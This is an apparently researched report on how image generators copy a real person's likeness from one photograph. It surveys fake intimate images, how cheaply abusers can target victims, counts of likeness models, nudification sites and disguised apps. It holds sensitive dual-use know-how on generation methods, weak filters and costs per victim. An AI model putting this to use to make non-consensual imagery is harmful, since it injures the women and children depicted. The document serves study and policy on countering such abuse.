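# Harms and Legal Responses as Single-Image Personalization Becomes Easy

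## How a generator copies a person from one photograph

Single-image personalization means generating new pictures of a particular real person from one reference photograph, without training the model on that person. It is one form of identity-preserving generation, which covers every way of putting a recognisable real person into a synthetic image. In 2022, identity-preserving generation usually required several photographs and a separate training run for each person. Many generators, including general commercial ones, can now produce a picture in seconds from one photograph and a written instruction.

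People use the technique to make avatars, advertising and studio-style portraits, and to repair old family photographs. People also use it for harassment, extortion and fraud, because it works the same way no matter who supplies the photograph.

### Fake intimate images and why they injure

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images, real or fake, that someone makes or shares without the consent of the person shown. A nudification tool is software that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children, including synthetic images where the law covers them. A nudification tool produces NCII when the person in the photograph has not consented, and if that person is a child, the result may also be CSAM.

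Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) point out in *Deepfakes on Demand* that AI-made NCII combines the ability to make sexual content with the ability to depict an identifiable person. Personalization provides the second ability.

Much of the harm from a fake nude occurs even when everyone knows it is fake. Classmates or colleagues who recognise the face have still seen that person in a sexual scene, and they may treat her differently afterwards. She has to discuss her own body with strangers, an employer or the police to deny that the image is real. A blackmailer only needs her to fear what others will think. Copies can also resurface years later without any explanation that they are fake. Hawkins and colleagues cite an estimate that 99% of sexual deepfakes (realistic synthetic images of identifiable people) target women and girls.

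### From noise to a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Developers train them by spoiling real pictures with random noise and adjusting a neural network until it predicts how to undo the damage. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, give the recent form of the spoiling step:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

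Here $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\varepsilon$ is pure noise, and $t$ runs from 0 (all picture) to 1 (all noise). From the blend $x_t$, the network must predict the direction from picture to noise, $v = \varepsilon - x_0$. For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.2, then at $t = 0.5$ the blend is 0.3 and the correct direction is −1.0. Moving half a unit against that direction gives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, the original brightness.

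To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. Countless pictures are compatible with that noise, so the network's early predictions are a blurry average of them. The program therefore takes only a small step toward that average, predicts again from the slightly clearer result, and repeats. This usually takes a few dozen steps, though accelerated models need fewer than ten. Most systems do this on a compressed version of the image and expand it to full size at the end.

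The text prompt steers each step. A text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), and layers called cross-attention let every region of the unfinished picture draw on the words most relevant to it. Many systems then amplify the effect with a technique that Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, set out. The network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and the program combines the two:

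$$\hat{\varepsilon} = w\,\varepsilon(x_t, c) + (1-w)\,\varepsilon(x_t)$$

With $w$ above 1, the formula exaggerates whatever difference the prompt made.

A text prompt alone cannot give a generator enough information to reproduce a particular private person's face. The generator may have learned a film star's face from thousands of training pictures paired with the star's name, but it has not learned to link a neighbour's name to her face, and a description of her ("brown eyes, narrow chin") fits many people. Developers have found three ways to supply the missing information.

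### Fine-tuning on several photographs

The older method is to change the model itself. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, took three to five pictures of a subject and captioned each with a rare, nearly meaningless string and an ordinary noun such as "dog". Further training on these pairs, known as fine-tuning, tied the string to that one dog, so any later prompt containing the string would produce that dog in a new setting. During this training, the model began to forget what other dogs look like and tended to repeat the poses in the photographs. Ruiz and colleagues countered both problems by also training on pictures of ordinary dogs that the original model had generated.

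DreamBooth's training run took about five minutes on a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). But all thirty test subjects were objects or pets, and people notice errors in a human face that they would overlook in a backpack. Li, Cao and colleagues (2023) report in *PhotoMaker* that portrait applications built on DreamBooth needed dozens of images and 10 to 30 minutes for each person. When they timed DreamBooth with four photographs, on an older GPU and a larger image model, it took 1,284 seconds (about 21 minutes).

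Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) made it possible to fine-tune a model with less memory. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method for language models. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains two small matrices whose product is added to them. To adjust a 1,000-by-1,000 table of a million weights, for example, it can train matrices of 1,000 by 4 and 4 by 1,000, which hold 8,000 numbers in total. On the language model GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable values by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory requirement by two-thirds. For image models, the result is a small add-on file that anyone with the same base model can load.

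Hawkins and colleagues found that by early 2025, makers of such files reported using as few as 20 photographs, a consumer computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, and about 15 minutes. Some of the most popular files drew on around 200 photographs. Online tutorials taught the technical skills. The remaining work was collecting suitable pictures, which is trivial when the subject is an actress but can be an obstacle when the subject seldom posts any.

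### Encoders that turn a face into numbers

In an encoder method, developers train an add-on once, on pictures of many people. It can then copy a face that was in none of those pictures without being trained again.

IP-Adapter, the system of Ye and colleagues, shows the mechanism in a simple form. An image encoder named CLIP, which its developers had trained to match pictures with captions, reduces the reference photograph to an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. A small network reshapes that list into four vectors of the same kind as the word vectors. Beside each cross-attention layer for the text, the add-on places another for the photograph, and the program sums their outputs:

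$$Z_{\text{new}} = \text{Attention}(Q, K, V) + \text{Attention}(Q, K', V')$$

$Q$ comes from the unfinished picture, $K$ and $V$ from the prompt, and $K'$ and $V'$ from the photograph, so the prompt can set the scene while the photograph supplies the subject. The add-on has only about 22 million adjustable values and does not change the generator, so it also works on other people's modified versions of the same base model.

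CLIP represents identity poorly, though. It was trained on captions, which seldom mention details such as the distance between someone's eyes, so it mostly captures composition, style and colour. *InstantID* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a face encoder, a face-recognition network that specialises in telling people apart and outputs a face embedding. It also added a module that marks the rough position of the eyes, nose and mouth with only five points, so the expression can still vary. InstantID needs one photograph and no training on the person, because its developers had already trained it on about 60 million images using 48 data-centre GPUs.

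PhotoMaker accepts any number of photographs and stacks their embeddings. Li and colleagues found that likeness improved with more photographs, and that adding a second one gave the clearest gain. If a single photograph doesn't show the person's profile or smile, the generator has to invent it. In the same timing test where DreamBooth took 21 minutes, PhotoMaker took 10 seconds and IP-Adapter took 12. Once someone builds a website that runs one of these methods, users may need only to know how to upload a file.

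Face encoders also capture nothing below the chin. *Beyond Facial Consistency* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a face encoder with a separate branch for hairstyle, body proportions and clothing, so the copy includes the whole figure.

### Measuring a likeness

Face embeddings also supply the usual measure of success. A face encoder converts the reference photograph into a vector $a$ and the generated face into a vector $b$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

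$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means they are nearly at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the reference is (2, 1, 2) and the generated face is (1, 2, 2). Multiplying the entries pairwise and adding gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each vector has length 3, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. A different person's face at (−2, 2, 1) gives −4 + 2 + 2 = 0, so its similarity to the reference is 0.

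Developers also use cosine similarity in training. In *PuLID*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe another encoder method of the same name, which they trained with a penalty of one minus the similarity, so the face in the example would have received a penalty of 0.11. They scored the finished system with a different face encoder, a sensible precaution because a model can adapt to the encoder used in training without getting better at copying faces.

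Scores from separate tests do not mix well, as the two papers that tested PhotoMaker and IP-Adapter show.

| Method | Li and colleagues | Guo and colleagues, first photo set | Guo and colleagues, second photo set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 0.498 | – | – |
| IP-Adapter | 0.671 | 0.619 | 0.615 |
| PhotoMaker | 0.618 | 0.271 | 0.193 |
| InstantID | – | 0.725 | 0.614 |
| PuLID | – | 0.733 | 0.659 |

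PhotoMaker scored respectably in its developers' own test and very poorly in a competitor's. The teams used different face encoders and photographs, and Guo and colleagues tested a later variant of IP-Adapter that reads faces. A third comparison, *Training for Identity, Inference for Controllability* (2025), also found low identity scores for PhotoMaker and for the face-reading IP-Adapter. These scores can rank methods within one test, but a score of 0.6 does not establish that a generated face counts as the person's.

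There is no agreed similarity threshold either. Xiao and colleagues required a similarity above 0.75 when they paired real photographs of the same people for training. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, report the share of outputs that pass at each of many thresholds. Suppose four attempts score 0.71, 0.64, 0.58 and 0.42. The average is about 0.59, yet half of the attempts pass at 0.6. The share is more informative about abuse than the average, because someone making fakes can discard the failures and keep the best image.

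Ren and colleagues also warn that similarity between embeddings is not the same as the likeness a human perceives, which depends on how well the viewer knows the subject. So they had ten volunteers, and people who knew them, judge about 1,000 pairs of images. A fake meant to fool strangers can therefore be a poorer likeness than one meant to fool someone who knows the subject well.

### Editors that take the photograph itself

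Image-editing models work without a separate face add-on. The user supplies a photograph and a written instruction, and the model returns an altered photograph or a new scene with the same person in it. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, which cuts the compressed photograph into small units and places them alongside the units of the picture it is generating. The network processes both sets together at every step. Its developers trained it on millions of related image pairs, and it copies a face the same way it copies a jacket or a lampshade. Generating an image takes three to five seconds. The developers also trained the model not to generate NCII or CSAM.

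Developers of general image editors now explicitly aim to preserve people's faces. Xu and colleagues gave Qwen-Image-2.0 a further round of training with a dedicated scorer that rewards it for keeping a face the same through an edit. The motive is product quality, since customers who change a background want the face to stay the same, but the improvement also helps anyone who uploads a picture of someone else.

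Ren and colleagues tested how well current models preserve a person's likeness. Given one clear reference photograph for each new scene, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 had an average similarity of 0.64, and a rival model, NB2, scored 0.50. When editing an existing photograph, they scored 0.68 and 0.62. GPT-Image-2's score fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 over four successive edits, and it did worse when the face was small in the frame. The researchers work for Phota Labs, which sells the system that ranked first, so their ranking deserves some suspicion, but other research also found that editing weakens likeness. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) tested five editors and recorded losses of identity in all of them, along with unrequested changes. Google's Nano-Banana and a commercial version of Kontext preserved faces best.

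These weaknesses offer little protection against nudification, because an edit to clothing can leave the face almost unchanged. Ren and colleagues note that such local edits preserve most of the facial structure. The generator invents the body, which face encoders don't score and few viewers could check for accuracy.

Studies disagree about whether fine-tuning still produces a better likeness. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) reports that it often does, but that it takes more time and computing. Wang and colleagues say that InstantID matches or beats LoRA files trained on several photographs, and DreamBooth came last for facial similarity in the PhotoMaker test. Ren and colleagues found that LoRA files improved likeness for several open models, though the results were uneven and picture quality sometimes visibly suffered. The number of photographs probably explains part of the disagreement,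 since the PhotoMaker test gave DreamBooth only four. Training on the person still seems to help. Phota's own product builds a reusable profile from a set of photographs, and adding it to GPT-Image-2 raised the score for new scenes from 0.64 to 0.78. But a fake can do harm without being the best likeness obtainable, and one photograph is already enough to come fairly close to that.

### What each method leaves behind

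Fine-tuning produces a likeness model, an add-on file trained to depict one person. The file can stay on a public website for years, and anyone who downloads it can use it. Uploaders usually name it after its subject. This is bad for the subject, but it also means that she can find the file, a host can delete it, and researchers can count such files (there are tens of thousands).

An encoder add-on does not identify anyone, because the same file works for every face. A particular person's embedding needs to exist only while the program is running. An image editor also leaves no personal file apart from the pictures it makes. If the editor runs on a company's servers, the user needs no special hardware, and the company receives the photograph and the instruction, so it can refuse the request or keep a record. If the user runs a downloaded open model on a sufficiently powerful computer, the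 developer receives neither the photograph nor the instruction.

Evidence that was once public has therefore moved into company logs or disappeared, and a search for files named after people will miss everything made with an encoder or an editor. All three methods still start with a photograph of the victim, so some researchers try to alter photographs before their owners post them, as in *IDProtector* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

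## What a lower cost per victim should change

When one photograph is enough to copy a person's likeness, targeting each additional victim takes less effort. This alone is enough to predict how abuse should change, and evidence from victims, tools and websites can test those predictions.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) breaks the older way of making a fake intimate image into four steps: finding a capable tool, collecting pictures of the target, generating the image in private, and posting it somewhere else. Each step took some effort, which presumably put some people off. Single-image personalization mainly reduces the work of collecting pictures, which has to be done again for each new victim.

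Generators had already removed a large obstacle to this kind of abuse. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) explains that someone who wanted to publish sexual images of a woman once had to take them or obtain them. Former partners often had such images, but classmates seldom did. With a generator, ordinary photographs are enough.

### The cost of 100 targets

Let $N$ be the number of targets, $k$ the number of photographs per target, $a$ the time it takes to find and crop one photograph, and $T$ the training time per target. Preparation then takes

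$$C = N\,(k\,a + T)$$

Hawkins and colleagues found that fine-tuning can take as few as about 20 photographs and 15 minutes of training per person. At that rate, 100 targets require 2,000 photographs and 25 hours of computing, while a single-image method needs 100 photographs and no training. If each photograph takes half a minute to find and crop (an assumed figure), preparing them takes almost 17 hours for fine-tuning and 50 minutes for the single-image method.

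The saving could be larger or smaller, because Hawkins and colleagues did not time the process themselves. With the 200 photographs used for some popular likeness models, the total would be 20,000. With the three to five that DreamBooth uses, it would be only 300 to 500, but the likenesses would be poorer.

The 25 hours of computing probably matter less than the number of photographs needed, because a computer can train overnight unattended. A stranger who needs twenty clear pictures of a girl cannot get them if only eight are online.

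The time saved also depends on how many people use the same model. Once someone has trained a likeness model of an actress, others can download it. If 400 people download it, the 15 minutes of training come to about two seconds each. Hardly anyone but the maker wants a likeness model of a particular schoolgirl, so he spends the full 15 minutes for his own use alone. Single-image methods therefore save a great deal of time for people who make fakes of someone they know, but little for people who make fakes of celebrities.

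### Four predictions

As faking each person takes less work, private people should make up a larger share of victims relative to celebrities. Their share is a better test of this prediction than their number, which could also rise if better tools increase fakes of everyone.

As single-image personalization becomes easier, more victims will probably be minors whose classmates made the images. A classmate already has a class photograph or can see the victim's social media account. He is unlikely to have a computer that can train a model, or the patience to train one, but he does have a phone. This prediction assumes that someone else runs the generator as a website, an app or a chatbot, since a phone can't easily run one itself.

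The number of fakes should jump within days of a popular service adding the feature. If every target required 20 photographs and a training run, few users would bother. When a fake requires only one photograph and one sentence, the main remaining obstacle is finding a tool that will make it, and a service that millions of people already use removes that obstacle. xAI provided a test in December 2025, when it added image editing to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Fontana and colleagues point out that Grok merges all four of the older steps, because the photograph is often already on X and the chatbot posts the result as a public reply.

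Removing likeness models should become less effective. When a host deletes one, anyone who still wants it has to find a copy or train a new one, but a person with a single-image tool needs neither. Good evidence of this change would be a fall in downloads of likeness models while the number of fakes held steady or grew. A failed removal campaign would not be enough, because removal can also fail when people keep copies. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) traced sexual models that users of the anonymous forum 4chan had shared. Nearly all the links led to one archive site, where 63% of the models had been deleted from their original host at least once and were still available.

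### One-photograph tools in 2019

Abusers had tools that needed only one photograph well before single-image personalization, but the face-swapping behind the first deepfakes required many. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who started a forum in November 2017 for putting female celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) describes a service that asked for 250 photographs and took two days to process them. At that rate, targeting 100 people one after another would have required 25,000 photographs and 200 days of processing. On the five deepfake pornography sites it covers, 99% of the people depicted worked in entertainment.

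DeepNude, an app released on 23 June 2019, could make a fake nude image from one photograph of a clothed woman in about 30 seconds. The free version put a large watermark across the image, and a $50 licence reduced it to a small label. Four days after the release, the news site Motherboard wrote about DeepNude, and visitors overwhelmed the app's servers. BBC News' *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* quotes the developers' explanation for withdrawing it: "The probability that people will misuse it is too high." They sold it three weeks later for $30,000, and by then other people were distributing copies.

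DeepNude could work from one photograph because it left the original face in place and did not have to reproduce it. It was a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of generator trained against a second network that learns to spot fakes. Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli (2020), in *Automating Image Abuse*, explain that later versions selected the clothing, marked where parts of the body should be, and painted those parts in. By 2019, then, undressing a new victim already required no additional training.

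Ajder and colleagues investigated a free Telegram bot, probably built on DeepNude's code. It started in July 2019 and ran on its operator's servers, so a user needed only a phone. By the end of July 2020, its two busiest channels had published 104,852 fake nudes. In a poll of its users, 70% said they wanted to target private individuals and 16% celebrities.

Face-swapping also came to need only one photograph. In 2019, according to MIT Technology Review, the Chinese app Zao used a single portrait to put a user's face into film scenes in seconds, and within three days it became the most downloaded free entertainment app in China's Apple store. Hao (2021), in *A horrifying new AI app swaps women into porn videos*, described a website that did the same with pornography. Input's *Activists deplatformed a deepfake porn app, but others remain* reports an estimate of 6.7 million visits in the month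 before the site went offline, which happened a day after Hao's article was published.

### The case for distribution, quality and safeguards

If making a fake nude of a stranger already took only one photograph in 2019, removing the need for fine-tuning cannot explain why fake nudes spread so much further afterwards. The causes would have to be things that changed after 2019, such as image quality, how easily people could find the tools, and whether developers tried to prevent abuse.

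Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that GANs were unstable and that viewers could often tell GAN images from real photographs. From 2022, diffusion models produced convincing images far more reliably.

Mainstream platforms have brought customers to nudification tools from the start, and they still do. In another poll, users of the Telegram bot often said they had found it through VK, Russia's largest social network, where Ajder and colleagues counted more than 380 pages devoted to explicit deepfakes. In the two weeks after the United States passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent, the news site Indicator found ten nudification tools with a presence on mainstream platforms.

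The evidence on safeguards is the most interesting because it comes from comparing generators of similar age. In April 2022, OpenAI released DALL-E 2 on its own servers, after removing sexual images from the training data and adding filters for prompts and outputs. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make fake nudes of particular people. Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as a free download with a filter that users could disable, and modified versions of it became the main tools for making such images.

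Stability AI then removed adult content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 and apparently allowed it again for the later SDXL, which created a rough natural experiment. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, a site where people share modified models, for versions tagged as sexual.

| Base model | Adult content in training data | Sexual models on Civitai | Sexual models per non-sexual model |
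|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Yes | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Filtered out | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | Apparently yes | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The drop from 37,075 to 186 overstates the filter's effect. The ratios of sexual to non-sexual models imply that non-sexual models also fell, from about 76,000 to about 900, so people largely abandoned version 2 for every purpose. Some Reddit users said they had dropped it because it could not produce nudity, so the filter may have caused both declines. But users also complained that it drew celebrities and artists' styles badly, and Kamachee and colleagues allow for other causes. The counts also include all sexual models, most of which may not depict a real person. Even so, the ratio fell by more than half and then recovered, even though DreamBooth had made it possible to fine-tune a generator on a particular person before version 2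 came out.

The 2019 history is still consistent with the argument from cost. At about the same time, face-swap services that needed hundreds of photographs were used almost entirely on celebrities, while most polled users of a bot that needed one photograph wanted images of private people. In BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea*, Giorgio Patrini, chief executive of Sensity, which published the Telegram report, said that so many private individuals were attacked because one Facebook profile picture was enough. The comparison is rough because it sets videos on public websites against a poll of self-selected users. If it holds, the number of photographs needed affects who becomes a victim, but for undressing the change came in 2019. Newer single-image methods extend that change to pictures in new poses and settings, and to video.

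### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Some of the predictions fit both explanations. The number of fakes should jump when a popular service adds one-photograph editing, whether the cause is the lower cost per victim or the service's reach, so other observations would better distinguish the two.

| Observation | If the end of fine-tuning matters most | If distribution, quality and safeguards matter most |
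|---|---|---|
| A new one-photograph method comes out, but no popular service adopts it | Private people's share of victims rises | Little changes |
| A popular service blocks sexual edits, but free downloadable tools remain | Users switch and the total recovers | The total stays lower |
| How many clear photographs each victim had online | More victims have fewer than 20 | No particular change |
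| Kind of fake | New scenes and video grow fastest | Undressing grows as well |

Helplines and police could collect the number of photographs by asking victims. Company logs would be the best source for the effect of a block, but they cover only that company's service, so researchers would also have to monitor where else its users might go.

Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 fakes from a 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. SDXL, the base for many likeness models, accounted for 36.4% of the fully generated images of celebrities and 18.2% of those of other people. Private people appeared in 60.3% of videos, which typically start from one photograph, and 53.5% of still images. The cost argument predicts the direction of both differences, but the seven-point gap for video is weak evidence because the program that separated celebrities from other people was right on only 88% of test images.

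Cui and colleagues' larger claim, that falling technical barriers partly explain a shift toward private targets, is less secure. Private people made up 55.8% of the targets on the 4chan board, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. But the earlier research covered places that concentrated on celebrities, including MrDeepFakes, a site that allowed no other targets. What users wanted seems to have changed much less. On the 4chan board, 75% of requests were for private people, close to the 70% in the Telegram poll that opened in 2019.

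Grok also edits a single photograph, but a smaller share of the people targeted with it in the same months were private individuals. Fontana and colleagues classified only 22.7% of the targets of its sexualised images as private. Another 25.1% were content creators, some of whom Cui and colleagues would have counted as private because they have small followings. Including all of them would raise the share to about 48%, still below 4chan's. The technology can make anyone a victim, but where people use it also affects whom they target, which is likely one reason for the difference. Requests to Grok in this sample were public posts on a network full of celebrities' pictures, whereas most people on the 4chan board post anonymously and some of those who make the fakes accept only private targets.

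A stronger test could borrow its design from *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). They studied the passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act through the House of Representatives and the closure of MrDeepFakes a week later, not a change in technology. For each of three websites, they compared the deepfake section with a weighted average of other pornographic sections that had tracked it before those events. They used the gap that opened afterwards to estimate the effect, and found no lasting fall in activity.

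Researchers could do the same with the release date of a single-image method, and measure private people's share of the targets instead of the number of posts. They would have to choose a release that no popular service adopted for some months, or they would again be unable to separate the effects of cost and distribution. They would also need data from before the release. 4chan soon deletes its threads, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro relied on a volunteer archive. They collected no images, but a study of who appears in the fakes would almost certainly need them.

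## Counts of the models and apps on offer

Researchers have counted the tools for making fakes more often than the people shown in them. Tools are easier to find, and counting them does not require collecting abusive images. Likeness models are especially easy to count because most are labeled with the name of the person they depict.

### Likeness models on two public sites

Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face, a general library of AI models. On Civitai, they collected the records of every model that its uploader had labelled "Celebrity". An initial check suggested that almost all of these were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. By the end of 2024, Civitai had 34,439 models with this label, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. About 200 likeness models on Hugging Face bring the total to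 almost 35,000.

Hawkins and colleagues studied a smaller set of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of downloadable generators, after leaving out variants with few downloads. Judging by names and descriptions, they found that about 2,080 depicted an identifiable person, and that 96% of those people appeared to be women. Of the 100 most popular "Celebrity" models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man, and two depicted groups.

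Some of the "celebrities" were not widely known. More than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram label, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Even so, private people probably make up a much smaller share of the people depicted on Civitai than of victims overall, because a search of public sites misses models that stay on their makers' computers, such as a model of a classmate.

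The 14.9 million downloads average about 430 per model, but they don't measure how many fakes people made, because a user may never open a downloaded model or may make thousands of pictures with it. Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models, for ethical reasons, so they could not check how sexual or convincing the results were. The number of models also doesn't measure how many people are depicted, since several uploaders can train models of the same actress.

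Labels are also a poor guide to purpose. Uploaders labelled 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", but only 0.2% "nude". Civitai banned sexual images of real people at the time, but it did not clearly ban models that could produce them, as long as the example pictures on the model's page were tame. Uploaders therefore had a good reason to avoid explicit labels.

Hardly anyone seems to have made these models for money. Civitai lets users tip uploaders, and the tips for all 34,439 models came to roughly $1,500. The models came from 2,804 accounts. About half of the accounts had uploaded only one, while one had uploaded 975.

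### A second count of Civitai

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected records of 231,252 models and 40.6 million images from Civitai, up to January 2025. They found that about 15% of the add-on files, or roughly 33,000, copied particular individuals. This is close to the number that Hawkins and colleagues found. The agreement is reassuring, though both teams relied on a single site's labels.

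The study also covers images on Civitai, where people shared these files. The proportion that the site classed as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. In a sample of about 40,000 images, female figures outnumbered male ones by six to one. Neither number measures NCII, because most of these images may not show a real person and automatic nudity filters wrongly flag women more often than men.

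Wagner and Cetinic gave each of the ten most downloaded complete generators on the site the one-word prompts "woman" and "man". The women in the images were mostly nude, and the men often wore work clothes. Even a likeness model with a harmless label can therefore easily produce a nude when its user loads it into one of these generators.

### Civitai's ban and the re-uploads

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people and removed at least 50,000 of them. That number is plausible given the earlier counts. Uploaders added almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models in December 2024, and at that rate the total would have reached about 46,000 by the ban.

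That July, 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that about 5,000 of the banned models had reappeared on Hugging Face. This was about a tenth of the number Civitai had removed, but many times the roughly 200 that Hawkins and colleagues had found on Hugging Face. Their search had covered only certain models with a minimum number of downloads, so the true increase is uncertain.

A tenth is also a minimum for the share of models that survived, because it covers only one website. Copies survive elsewhere too, including in the archive that Cui and colleagues traced from 4chan. The ban made likeness models harder to find for people who would not have looked beyond Civitai. It is unknown whether it reduced the number of fakes, because people who already had the files could keep using them, and others could switch to a tool that needs only one photograph.

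### Websites that sell fake nudes

Most services in that last group are businesses. For *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2024), Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues gathered 24 nudification websites from campaign groups and online lists of popular tools, stopping when further lists produced no new names. Four had gone offline by July 2024, when the researchers examined the other 20. They uploaded no photographs because they thought it unethical to give anyone's picture to such companies. The study therefore covers what the sites advertised, which may differ from what they delivered.

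Eighteen of the sites offered automatic undressing, one swapped faces onto other bodies, and one passed photographs to human editors. Nineteen specialised in women. Nine could also place the person in a sexual scene. Only seven told users, at the age check or before generating an image, that they needed the consent of the person in the photograph, and none verified it.

At the cheapest paid tier, the automated sites charged an average of 31 cents per image, ranging from 6 cents to $1. A thousand images would cost $310 at the average price and $60 at the lowest (the paper misprints this as $6). The site with human editors charged $20 per image, about 65 times the automated average. At the average automated price, one fake nude of each of 100 people would cost about $31, ignoring any minimum purchase.

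| Payment method | Sites that accepted it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 17 |
| PayPal | 8 |
| Credit cards | 7 |

Five sites accepted only cryptocurrency. The other 15 relied at least partly on conventional payment companies, which could refuse to serve them. Four sites gave a discount for paying in cryptocurrency. Similar pressure from payment companies led to Civitai's ban, but it would probably work less well on these sites because most already had a form of payment that card companies do not control.

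The number of websites is also a poor measure of the number of separate tools. Five of the 20 sold access to their software, for $20 to $299, so that other people could resell the service under their own names. Eight paid a commission for bringing in customers, usually 25% to 50% of the revenue. Someone can therefore open a new nudification website without having a model, and several sites may stop working if one supplier does.

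### Apps that pose as ordinary tools

In November 2026, WIRED reported on a network of apps that hid similar services behind everyday functions, drawing on research by the nonprofit AI Forensics. *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how AI Forensics researcher Paul Bouchaud examined the code of a Google Play app that offered new hairstyles and outfits. People who installed it from the store in the usual way saw those features, but people who arrived through an advertisement on Meta's platforms could instead see a web page inside the app for making sexual images.

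Other apps in the network posed as pet photo editors, language tutors and workout coaches, according to *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026). Each app contacted a server that determined which version appeared. The choice depended partly on whether the user had arrived through an advertisement, but the researchers could not establish all the criteria. Apple told WIRED that the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers changed the web content afterwards.

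Bouchaud found the related apps through configuration data on their websites. The investigation produced several totals, which count quite different things:

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 444 | App records that AI Forensics linked to the network, whether or not the apps were still available |
| 27 | Linked apps on Google Play on 11 September 2026 |
| 21 | Linked apps on Apple's App Store on the same day |
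| More than 84,000 | Meta advertisements since January 2026 that matched the network's pattern |
| 19 | Apps that Apple removed after WIRED gave it the web addresses |
| 209 | Apps that Meta says it blocked from advertising |

The headline figure of more than 400 overstates what someone could have installed on a given day. On 11 September, the two stores together had 48 listings from the network. But this was only one network, which Bouchaud found because its websites shared data. Developers who keep their apps separate would be harder to find this way.

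Many developers do not need to disguise their apps, because ordinary apps often lack a filter that blocks nudity. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, searched both stores for face-swapping apps and found 420. They could test only 155, partly because many of the others had no face-swap feature or let users put a face only into the developer's own pictures. In each test, they asked the app to put a clothed person's face on a nude body. They used four pairs of AI-generated pictures, one each for a light-skinned man, a light-skinned woman, a dark-skinned man and a dark-skinned woman.

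All four swaps worked in 109 of the 155 apps (70%). Thirty apps blocked all four, and the remaining 16 blocked some. In eight of those 16, the filter failed only for people with dark skin, so a test using only light-skinned faces would have classed those eight apps as safe. None of the 155 apps mentioned nudity in its store description. The researchers supplied the nude body, so the test covers less than the word "nudification" might suggest. A successful swap shows that the app had no effective filter, but not that it could invent a body under someone's clothes.

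### Whether supply has moved to general tools

These studies don't establish whether supply has moved from likeness models to single-photograph tools, because the researchers looked in different places and used different methods. Only the order of the dates gives that impression. The large counts of likeness models stop in January 2025, the website study dates from 2024, and the app investigations date from 2026. None of the studies counted both likeness models and single-photograph tools in the same way over several years, which a convincing test would have to do.

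The evidence from before Civitai's ban does not suggest that likeness models were dying out. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads jumped in August 2024, when the Flux generator came out, and were still high in December, by which time 44% of the Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people. IP-Adapter and InstantID could already copy a face from one photograph, but people kept training likeness models, presumably because they wanted a better likeness or already knew the method.

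After the ban, a fall in Civitai's downloads is no longer evidence that people are switching to single-image tools. Civitai removed the models itself, so downloads would have collapsed even if demand had not changed.

The evidence is better that developers have changed how they present the tools. In 2024, 17 of the 20 websites that Gibson and colleagues studied showed nude or partly nude women on their opening pages. By 2026, comparable services were appearing under the guise of pet portraits and language lessons, and most of the ordinary face-swapping apps in the test accepted a nude picture. Hugging Face, where some of the banned likeness models reappeared, also hosts general image editors that don't need a model of the victim.

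This change makes supply harder to count. A likeness model has one subject, and a nudification website has one main purpose, but a general editor becomes a tool for abuse only if it lacks a working filter. Its developer can add or remove that filter without changing the app's name or store page.

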